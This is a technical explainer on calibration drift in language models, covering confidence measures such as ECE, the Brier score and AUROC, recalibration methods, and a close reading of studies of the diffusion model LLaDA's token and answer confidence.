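# Calibration drift during language model generation: when later confidence separates right from wrong better but misstates the odds

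## How confidence can rank answers better and still be wrong about the odds

Calibration drift is a change in how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy between earlier and later points of producing one output. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model assigns, or that an observer derives from the model, as the chance that the output is correct. People use this number to judge the odds, which requires calibration, meaning that 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. They also use it to rank answers, which requires only discrimination, meaning that correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones.

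As a model generates text, its confidence can get better at separating right from wrong while getting worse at matching the odds of being right. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) reported this pattern in a model called LLaDA. A later example uses ten invented answers to show how both changes can happen together.

### Token confidence and stated confidence

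Most language models are autoregressive: they write tokens, the word pieces of a text, one after another, each conditioned on those before it. For an input $x$, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of an output with the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as a product, with one factor for each token:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

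Token confidence is any confidence score computed from these probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it may be the probability of the answer letter. For a longer answer, it may be the product of all $n$ token probabilities, but this product shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the $n$-th root, which brings the score back to 0.9. Because of these choices, two papers can report different numbers for "the model's confidence" in the same answer.

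A diffusion language model starts from masked positions and fills them in over repeated passes, called denoising steps. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the model computes a probability for every vocabulary token at every position. The most probable token is the candidate for that position, and its probability is the confidence. Under a common decoding rule, the model then fills in every masked position whose confidence reaches a threshold, or the most confident one if none does.

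This makes a diffusion model convenient for studying drift. Researchers can track its confidence at the same position at steps 3, 10 and 30. An autoregressive model computes a token's probability once, when it writes the token, so experimenters have to construct their own early and late readings. For instance, they can interrupt a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and ask for an answer at that point.

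Stated confidence is what the model reports in words or numbers when asked. In the formal set-up of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a reasoning model generates its confidence conditioned on the question, its reasoning and its answer, so the confidence is itself generated text that depends on what the model has already written. Stated confidence is useful in practice because users can see it, while most never see token probabilities.

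A model's stated confidence can also change with the format in which it is requested. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in several formats. Ratings from 0 to 100 barely correlated with ratings on a scale of five verbal labels (a rank correlation of 0.13). Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, a crowding near the top known as saturation. When a third format let the models pass on a question and penalised wrong answers, they passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had given a rating of 90 or more.

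Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. An experiment that finds drift in one therefore doesn't show whether the other drifts too.

### Late in the output, not in the network or in training

"Late" will always mean late in producing one output. Calibration also changes along two other axes, and the literature uses similar words for them.

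One is depth in the network. A model computes each token by passing information through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional confidence at each layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) did this in *Calibration Across Layers* for several open-weight models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They found a "confidence correction phase" in the upper layers, where the models adjust their confidence after the choice of answer has settled. All of this happens within the prediction of a single token, and the model goes through the full stack again for each token it writes.

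Calibration can also worsen during training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the quality of its probabilities got worse. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found something similar in small GPT-2 language models. Over 3,000 training steps, the models grew more confident while the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On news text from outside the training data, the gap rose from about 0.033 to 0.040. The gap grew in all five training runs, though 0.0058 is still excellent calibration.

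Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, used saved checkpoints of the much larger Olmo 3 and Marin models to test whether confidence estimators adjust as a model learns. Existing methods did well on the full set of questions but much less well on those where the model's knowledge had changed, meaning that one checkpoint got the question right and another got it wrong.

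Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, also affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation that links calibration to the cross-entropy loss of ordinary pretraining, a loss that reinforcement learning does not use. Post-training affects how well calibrated a model is to begin with, but it cannot by itself explain a change between step 3 and step 30 of one output, because the model's weights are the same at both steps.

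### Three properties and their measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by a condition on every confidence level $p$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration describes groups of outputs. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the 30% that are wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes both from the usefulness of confidence for selective prediction (answering only above some cut-off and abstaining otherwise), and notes that each of the three can fail without the others failing.

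Sharpness is how close the scores lie to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and events, and sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts alone, so one can compute sharpness without checking any answers. They advised forecasters to be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, explains that this advice works when forecasts are calibrated, because the sharpest of them are then also the most accurate. Without calibration, a sharper forecast need not be more accurate, since a model can become very sharp by giving every answer a score of 0.99.

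The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts $N$ outputs into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

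The Brier score needs no groups. With $p_i$ for the confidence in output $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, it is the mean squared difference:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score $s^+$ than the score $s^-$ of a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count half:

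$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### Ten answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them correct, and a researcher measures its confidence in each answer once early in generation and once late. The answers are the same both times.

| Reading | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
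| Early | 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Early | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Late | 0.99 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Early on, confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so ECE is 0. Each group contributes 1.2 to the sum of squared differences, so the Brier score is 2.4/10 = 0.24. AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 9 pairs and the same score in 12. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60, not much better than chance.

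Late in generation, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.19 in the top group and 0.70 in the bottom group, and ECE is their average, 0.445. The Brier score is 0.423, worse than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to every answer. But the correct answer now has higher confidence in 16 of the 25 correct-wrong pairs and ties in 8, for an AUROC of (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Keeping only the five most confident answers would give a 40% error rate early and 20% late.

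So the late scores sort much better and are badly wrong about the odds. A decomposition of the Brier score, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, puts both facts into one equation. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give it in a form that suits the example. Let $n_k$ outputs share the score $p_k$, let $a_k$ be the accuracy among them, and let $\bar{a}$ be the accuracy overall:

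$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is an error term despite its name, so a higher value is worse. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and in the example it is 0.25 at both readings.

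| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0.263 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.423 | 0.445 | 0.80 |
| Late, recalibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |

Resolution has grown ninefold. The reliability term has grown by far more in absolute size, which is why the total gets worse.

Rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016 show this combination in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues decompose the forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better. The European Centre's ensemble system, among the best in the world, separated rainy days from dry ones better than a simple forecast based on climate records (0.044 against 0.032 on their version of the resolution term). But its calibration error was three times as large (0.066 against 0.022), so its overall score was worse (0.266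 against 0.234). Forecasting the same average chance of rain every day would have scored 0.244.

### Repairing the late scores

The last row of the table shows the late scores after recalibration, which uses labelled examples (outputs already marked right or wrong) to map raw confidence to better-matched probabilities. Here the map sends 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.90 to 0.2. The order of the answers does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.80, but ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score falls to 0.16, well below the early 0.24. Even before recalibration, the late scores carried more information about correctness than the early ones, although they misstated the probabilities.

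No such repair is available for the early scores. They already match the odds, and relabelling two groups with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 will not pull them further apart. This is the asymmetry that makes the whole pattern interesting: with enough labels one can often fix calibration afterwards, while discrimination has to be in the scores already. ("Enough" is important. Nobody should fit a map to ten answers, which stand here for a large sample with the same proportions, and the map is only good for new outputs that resemble the labelled ones.)

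The best-known method is temperature scaling. It takes the log-odds of a confidence $p$, divides them by one fitted number $T > 0$, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them away from it. Fitting picks the $T$ that makes the labelled outcomes most probable. For a classifier with many options, or a model with a whole vocabulary, the raw scores of all options are divided by $T$ before they become probabilities. The top choice stays the same, but the order of confidence between different outputs can change somewhat because it also depends on the runners-up.

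Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. On their image tasks, it also beat more flexible methods.

Temperature scaling would fail on the ten answers, however, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, but the 0.90 group has to drop to 0.2. The best temperature, about 8.8, turns 0.99 into 0.63 and 0.90 into 0.56, which leaves an ECE of 0.27 and a Brier score of 0.24, no better than the early reading. Platt scaling, an older, related method, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and then adds another. With a factor of about 1.16 and a shift of about −3.93, it maps 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.90 to 0.2 exactly. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing step function, would also work. A report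 that temperature scaling did not repair some late scores may therefore only mean that the error was a shift, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

### What each number leaves out

ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.6 confidence, two of them correct, and five at 0.4, three of them correct. The more confident answers are correct less often, and ECE is 0.2 when the two sets are grouped separately. If all ten are in one group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so ECE is a perfect 0. Grouping also matters with real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration of one set of rain forecasts using 9, 10 and 11 groups, and the plots differed drastically.

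Saturation makes this worse. If nearly all scores lie above 0.9 and the groups are tenths, nearly all outputs fall into one group, and ECE for an overconfident model is mean confidence minus accuracy. The same happens with several groups if they all err in the same direction. In the late reading, mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.5, which gives the earlier ECE of 0.445. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.945 would have the same ECE but an AUROC of 0.5. As confidence approaches 1, ECE approaches the error rate, so a high late ECE may show little more than that the model assigns high confidence to every answer and is often wrong.

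*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence yields a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE) when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors because it is the same for every answer.

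The Brier score avoids the grouping problem and is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. But it combines calibration and discrimination into one number. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the decomposition to every strictly proper score and concludes that, when two forecasts are compared, one's lack of reliability may be offset by the other's lack of resolution. (Bröcker also mentions that some authors call the resolution term "sharpness", a word used differently here.) The Brier score can therefore rise from early to late whether discrimination improves, worsens or stays the same.

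The Brier score can also improve when the answers change during generation, even if the confidence scores get no better. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the uncertainty term drops from 0.25 to 0.16, which can improve the Brier score by 0.09. Researchers comparing two time points therefore need the separate terms, or at least the accuracy at each.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount or if all of them are compressed, in the same order, into the range from 0.98 to 0.99. Saturation therefore need not hurt it. Token confidences of 0.9990 and 0.9997 still rank two outputs, whereas a model that states "99%" for both ties them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. That seems right for a system that should act only when the chance of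 error is below 5%, but wrong for one that sends the least confident tenth of its answers to a human reviewer, which needs only the order. Even then, a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that any particular score is accurate, and one in five of the late answers at 0.99 was incorrect.

### Equal ECE, unequal resolution

Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show that confidence signals with similar ECE can differ greatly in other ways. They compared three signals on factual questions and math problems: the model's stated confidence, the output of a probe (a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal state before it starts to answer), and agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Before the study, they registered a prediction that agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst.

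The prediction failed. Across all test questions, the ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the difference between the best and worst was well within statistical noise. But agreement had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.

Those three averages cover different sets of questions because not every signal was available for every question. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 842 questions that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

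| Signal | ECE, 10 groups | ECE, 15 groups | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0366 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0704 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

On matched questions the tie in ECE disappears, and agreement clearly has the worst ECE. It still has twice the resolution of stated confidence, and here that gain outweighs its calibration error, so it also has the best Brier score. Choosing by ECE would have meant picking the least informative of the three signals. The probe's ECE is level with that of stated confidence when the data are split into 10 groups, but much worse when the same data are split into 15.

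Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. A score that stays close to the accuracy of its own task can still show some resolution in the pooled data because tasks differ in difficulty, so part of the 0.0316 resolution probably doesn't reflect any ability to tell right from wrong answers within a task. The study covers a single model family of up to 7 billion parameters. It also compares different signals rather than one signal at different times, as a study of drift would, but the same measurement problem applies directly to drift. Two readings with the same ECE can differ by a factor of two in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reading with the worse ECE can be the more informative one.

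## Token confidence as LLaDA fills in Wikipedia text

In April 2026, Lu tracked the confidence of a diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B-Base, while it restored missing words in passages from Wikipedia. Lu had the original passages, so the model's confidence could be compared with its accuracy at any denoising step. The two agreed closely at the first step, but by the last step they differed by more than 40 percentage points on average. Lu also described the later confidence as "more discriminative", meaning better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, but the published averages suggest it was worse at this.

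*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. "Base" marks the version without instruction tuning. LLaDA is trained to predict the original tokens in texts where a random share of them, from almost none to almost all, has been masked. Lu's task is very close to this training task, at least at the first step.

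### What Lu recorded

Lu took passages of 10 to 25 tokens from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, masked 40% of the tokens in each, and let LLaDA fill them in over 32 denoising steps. Lu ran the experiment three times, with random seeds 42, 43 and 44. Each run had 1,873 masked positions across 200 evaluation passages, or about nine per passage.

At each step, Lu logged confidence and entropy for the originally masked positions. Confidence is again the probability of the most likely token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it.

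A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the original token, so a good synonym counts as an error. This makes measured accuracy lower than a human reader would judge it. The rule can't explain the drift, though, because it also applies at the first step, where confidence and accuracy agree.

Lu also saved the model's internal activations and trained linear probes on them, using another 1,000 passages per run. At the last step, these probes recovered a masked word's part of speech 60.2% of the time and its exact token 15.5% of the time. Predicting the exact token is much harder because there are about 3,400 possible answers, and a third of the evaluation tokens never occurred among the probe's training examples. Lu therefore concludes from the two figures only that grammatical category is easier to recover than the exact word.

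Commitment is the step at which the prediction for a position settles. Numbers settled first, at step 3.37 on average, followed by nouns (4.07), verbs (4.46), function words such as "the" and "of" (4.92), and punctuation (4.97). The typical position therefore had its final token about a sixth of the way through the 32 steps. Much of what changes afterward is the probability assigned to tokens that have already settled.

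How early a token settled was related to whether it was right, though not in a simple way:

| Step at which the token settled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 29.8% |
| 10 or later | 47.3% |

Tokens that settled immediately were right about twice as often as those that settled between steps 5 and 9. The partial recovery in accuracy after step 10 is less certain, because it did not appear when Lu divided the tokens into early, middle and late groups. Accuracy in those groups was 62.8%, 35.1% and 33.8%.

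### The drift in calibration

Lu gives calibration figures for the run with seed 42:

| | Step 0 | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.415 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.414 |

Both measures levelled off at about step 16, so calibration did not improve or get much worse in the second half of the run. The final Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

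At the end, mean confidence was 0.877 for correct tokens and 0.819 for wrong ones, and mean entropy was 0.774 and 1.173, respectively. The model was somewhat less certain of its errors, as it should be, but a mean confidence of 0.819 in wrong tokens is severe overconfidence.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar first-step figure in *DSL-LLaDA*. They tested the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA on 100 passages from WikiText-103, using one pass of the model and scoring only the masked positions. ECE was 0.039 with 30% of the tokens masked and 0.037 with 50% masked, close to Lu's 0.034 at 40%. LLaDA seems to be well calibrated on its first pass over a Wikipedia passage with masked tokens.

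The last-step figure comes from one run of one model. Sampling error over 1,873 positions could not explain the difference between 0.034 and 0.415, so the drift in that run is real. But a single run can't show how much the size of the drift varies with the seed, the text or the number of steps.

In another experiment, Lu interrupted the denoising at a chosen step, masked some of the filled positions again, and let the model continue. Final accuracy fell most when the interruption came between steps 15 and 18. The loss reached 10.9 percentage points, nearly all of it at the re-masked positions. Lu concluded that the middle of the run is the most sensitive part, but the most damaging step depended heavily on the set-up. It was step 23 on WikiText-2, a smaller collection of Wikipedia text. It was step 10 when Lu masked 30% of the tokens at the start, and step 31, the last, when Lu masked 50%.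 With a 16-step schedule, it was step 15, also the last. The calibration drift may depend on the set-up too.

### Did the later scores rank tokens better?

Comparing AUROC at the first and last steps would answer this directly, but Lu doesn't report AUROC by step. Other researchers have measured it by denoising phase for LLaDA's answers to math problems. The difference between the means, 0.877 and 0.819, can't replace that comparison, because it can be large when the ranking is poor or small when the ranking is good, depending on how much the scores vary within each set.

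Lu's averages allow a rough reconstruction of the final step, though Lu did not measure the reconstructed values. The reconstruction assumes that confidence exceeded accuracy in every group used to compute ECE, in which case ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. It also assumes that the mean confidences of 0.877 and 0.819, which are averages over the three runs, hold for the run with seed 42.

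Let $a$ be the final accuracy. Mean confidence is then

$$\bar{p} = 0.877\,a + 0.819\,(1-a)$$

and setting $\bar{p} - a = 0.415$ gives $a \approx 0.43$ and $\bar{p} \approx 0.84$. The model was right about 43% of the time and was on average 84% confident. An accuracy of 43% fits Lu's figures for the early, middle and late groups if about three tokens in ten settled early.

The Brier score then shows how much the confidence scores varied. Write $y$ for correctness, 1 or 0. The mean squared difference between $p$ and $y$ splits into their variances, their covariance and the squared gap between their means:

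$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,y) + (\bar{p}-a)^2$$

Every term except $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ can now be calculated. $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is $a(1-a)$, or 0.245. The covariance is this variance times the difference in mean confidence between correct and wrong tokens, $0.245 \times 0.058 \approx 0.014$. The squared gap is $0.415^2 \approx 0.172$. With a Brier score of 0.414, this leaves 0.025 for $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, a standard deviation of about 0.16.

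The final confidence scores of correct and wrong tokens differ by about 0.06 on average, while scores typically vary by 0.16. The correlation between confidence and correctness is about 0.18. If the scores in both sets followed bell curves with the same spread, AUROC would be about 0.60. Scores this close to 1 can't quite follow bell curves, so 0.60 is only a rough guide to what a correlation of 0.18 means.

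If accuracy rises roughly linearly with confidence, the resolution term of the Brier score is about 0.01. The uncertainty term is 0.245, which is also the Brier score for assigning 0.43 to every token. The resolution of the final confidence scores offsets only a few per cent of the uncertainty term, and their calibration error adds far more to the Brier score than resolution subtracts.

The correlation estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that no group was underconfident. If some were, the true accuracy was higher than 0.43, because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The final scores would then look worse at ranking, with a correlation of 0.11 if accuracy were 0.50. The second assumption, that seed 42 had the same gap between correct and wrong tokens as the average run, matters more. But even if seed 42's gap were 0.10 instead of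 0.058, the correlation would rise only to about 0.24.

### What counts as correct at step 0

To tell whether discrimination rose or fell, we need the same information for step 0. The model's best guess at step 0 isn't always the token it ends up with, so a researcher could score the step-0 confidence against whether the final token is correct or against whether the step-0 guess is correct. It's unclear from Lu's published numbers which method produced the 0.034 and 0.126.

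Suppose first that it was eventual correctness. The labels are then the same at both steps, and so is the uncertainty term, 0.245. The step-0 Brier score of 0.126 is about 0.12 below this. Since resolution is the only term that lowers the Brier score, it must be at least 0.12:

| Scored against the final tokens | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability (calibration error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
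| Step 0 | 0.126 | 0.245 | about 0.12 | close to 0 |
| Last step | 0.414 | 0.245 | about 0.01 | about 0.18 |

On this reading, the scores became much worse at separating correct tokens from wrong ones. At step 0, resolution divided by uncertainty was 0.49, meaning the scores accounted for about half of the uncertainty in which tokens would be right. When scores are nearly calibrated, this ratio is about equal to the difference in mean confidence between correct and wrong tokens. Mean confidence at step 0 would have been about 0.7 for tokens that ended up correct and 0.2 for those that ended up wrong. By the last step, it had risen to 0.877 for correct tokens and 0.819 for wrong ones.

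Now suppose the labels at step 0 describe the model's guesses at that step. The uncertainty term then depends on the fraction of those guesses that were right, $a_0$, which Lu doesn't report. Resolution is at least $a_0(1-a_0) - 0.125$, where 0.125 is the Brier score minus the smallest reliability term that an ECE of 0.034 allows.

| Accuracy of the guesses at step 0 | Minimum resolution at step 0 |
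|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.84 | 0.01 |

Late confidence could have had the higher resolution only if the guesses at step 0 were right about 84% of the time or more, or 16% or less. LLaDA is much better than 16% at this task. An early accuracy of 84% is hard to believe, because the model would then have had to replace about half of its correct words with errors.

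The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives an outside estimate of accuracy at step 0. In a single pass, the instruction-tuned LLaDA correctly predicted 65.1% of the masked tokens when 30% of the text was masked, and 52.2% when half was masked. Lu masked 40%, which is between the two. The comparison isn't exact, because Lu's passages had at most 25 tokens and Yu's had 20 to 80 words, so the model had less context in Lu's test and was probably less accurate. But any accuracy from 0.43 to 0.65 gives a step-0 resolution of at least 0.10, about ten times the estimate for the last step.

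There is also a general reason not to expect better ranking here. Every token added to the passage after step 0 is LLaDA's own guess, so the model gains no new evidence about the missing words, unlike a model that writes out a calculation or retrieves a document. More passes may still let it make better use of the words that were visible from the start, for instance by checking whether neighbouring guesses fit together.

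Lu's study is good evidence for one half of the pattern, that calibration gets worse. The other half is that confidence gets better at separating right from wrong, but the available averages suggest that this separation gets worse too. Lu could check this quickly from the saved trajectories by computing AUROC at each step, once with the labels for that step's guesses and once with the final labels.

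### Confidence in a word that is already on the page

The drift may also come from a change in the model's input. At step 0, all the positions that Lu tracks are masked, and confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any candidate for the missing word. Once the model fills a position, the chosen token becomes part of the input, so the highest probability at that position is then a prediction about a word the input already contains.

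The late readings almost certainly come from positions that were already filled. Each passage has about nine masked positions and 32 steps in which to fill them. A common sampling routine for LLaDA-type models assigns a whole number of positions to each step and gives any remainder to the earliest steps. With nine positions, it would fill one at each of the first nine steps and none in the other 23. Lu may have used another schedule, and calibration levels off at step 16, which suggests a slower one. But on any schedule that fills positions at an even rate, at most about one in nine is still masked at the last pass.

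This matters because of how LLaDA learns. Nie and colleagues train it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text of $L$ tokens, $x_t$ is the same text with a share $t$ of its tokens masked, and $\mathrm{M}$ is the mask. The bracketed condition equals 1 at masked positions and 0 everywhere else. At a masked position, the logarithm penalises any departure from the true odds, because the logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. At a visible position the loss is zero whatever the model predicts.

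Training therefore pushes LLaDA toward calibrated confidence at masked positions, which fits the low ECE at step 0, but doesn't directly calibrate its confidence at filled positions. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason such models have trouble locating their own errors. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) also warns that the probabilities of already generated tokens are unreliable for finding mistakes. The standard LLaDA decoder avoids the problem by not using these probabilities. It sets the confidence of every filled token to 1, which keeps the token in place.

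LLaDA isn't trained to predict tokens at visible positions, and there it mostly repeats the token it was given. Yu and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in their Wikipedia passages with random ones, masked nothing, and ran the model once. Its top prediction matched the existing token at 90.9% of the untouched positions. At the corrupted positions, it recovered the original token only 13.1% of the time. With plausible substitutes instead of random tokens, it recovered 10.2%. A model that tends to copy its input will have high confidence in right and wrong tokens alike, much as Lu found at the last step.

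Token probabilities still carry some information about errors. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B-Base, the model Lu used, on short programs in which they had replaced one token so that the program failed its tests. The wrong tokens had a mean probability 0.235 below that of the others. The wrong token was the least probable in its program only 17.8% of the time, but it was among the five least probable 77.0% of the time. In Dream-7B, another diffusion model, the mean gap was much larger, at 0.578, yet the wrong token was the least probable only 9.4% of the time, so the difference in means was a poor guide to the ranking here.

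These figures aren't directly comparable with Lu's, because Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the token in place, whereas Lu used the highest probability of any token. When the model gives its highest probability to a token other than the one in place, Lu's measure records the probability of that other token. A high score late in generation can therefore reflect confidence in a different token, which would further weaken the link between confidence and correctness.

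One remedy is to read each token's probability when the decoder fills its position, before the token becomes part of the input. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* does this to compute the confidence of a whole output, and contrasts it with averaging the probabilities from one final pass over the finished text. Reading probabilities as positions are filled gives only one score per position, so it can't show how confidence at a position changes. To study drift, a researcher could mask one filled position again at various steps and read the model's confidence there, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that later steps may become overconfident and recommend a separate calibration curve for each step. A task like Lu's would also need separate curves for masked and filled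 positions.

Masking a position again would probably not remove all of the overconfidence, because some of the surrounding words are also the model's guesses. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small Sudoku puzzles with a version of LLaDA fine-tuned for the game. The researchers masked a single wrong digit, left everything else in place, and had the model predict the digit again. The model gave the same wrong digit a mean probability of 0.869. The mean was 0.962 when they waited sixteen steps after the error before masking it. The two averages cover different sets of errors, so the rise is only suggestive, but both times the model was very confident in a mistake that it could no longer copy from that position.

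The Sudoku experiment also includes the comparison missing from Lu's. Oh and colleagues measured how well confidence separated correct from wrong digits at the pass that first filled a cell, while the cell was still masked, and again in the finished puzzle, with the digits visible. AUROC fell from 0.732 to 0.685, so the later scores ranked the answers no better than the earlier ones. The decline is modest, and the errors at the two measurements may not be the same, because the decoder could revise digits along the way.

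## LLaDA's confidence in its answers to math problems

Whereas Lu scored LLaDA's confidence in single words, Li, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *The Confidence Paradox*, scored its confidence in whole answers to math problems. LLaDA's confidence late in generation separated correct from incorrect solutions better than the token confidence of two autoregressive models of similar size did, but it overstated LLaDA's accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

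LLaDA's confidence shows good discrimination but bad calibration when measured once, after the answer is complete. That measurement doesn't show that either property changed during generation. Li and colleagues also measured AUROC during denoising, and found that it rose while mean confidence stayed the same.

### One extra pass over the finished answer

LLaDA first completes its answer. Li and colleagues then run the model once more on the question $x$ and the finished answer $y$, which has $L$ tokens, and take the probability of each token in the answer. The confidence score is the mean of these probabilities:

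$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y)$$

The mean is over tokens, not denoising steps. Each token $y_i$ is also part of the input, so LLaDA is assigning probabilities to tokens already in its input, which it is never trained to do. For the autoregressive models, the score is the same mean, but each probability depends only on the tokens before it.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

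| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 31.2% | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 11.7% | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoregressive | 9.0% | 0.737 |

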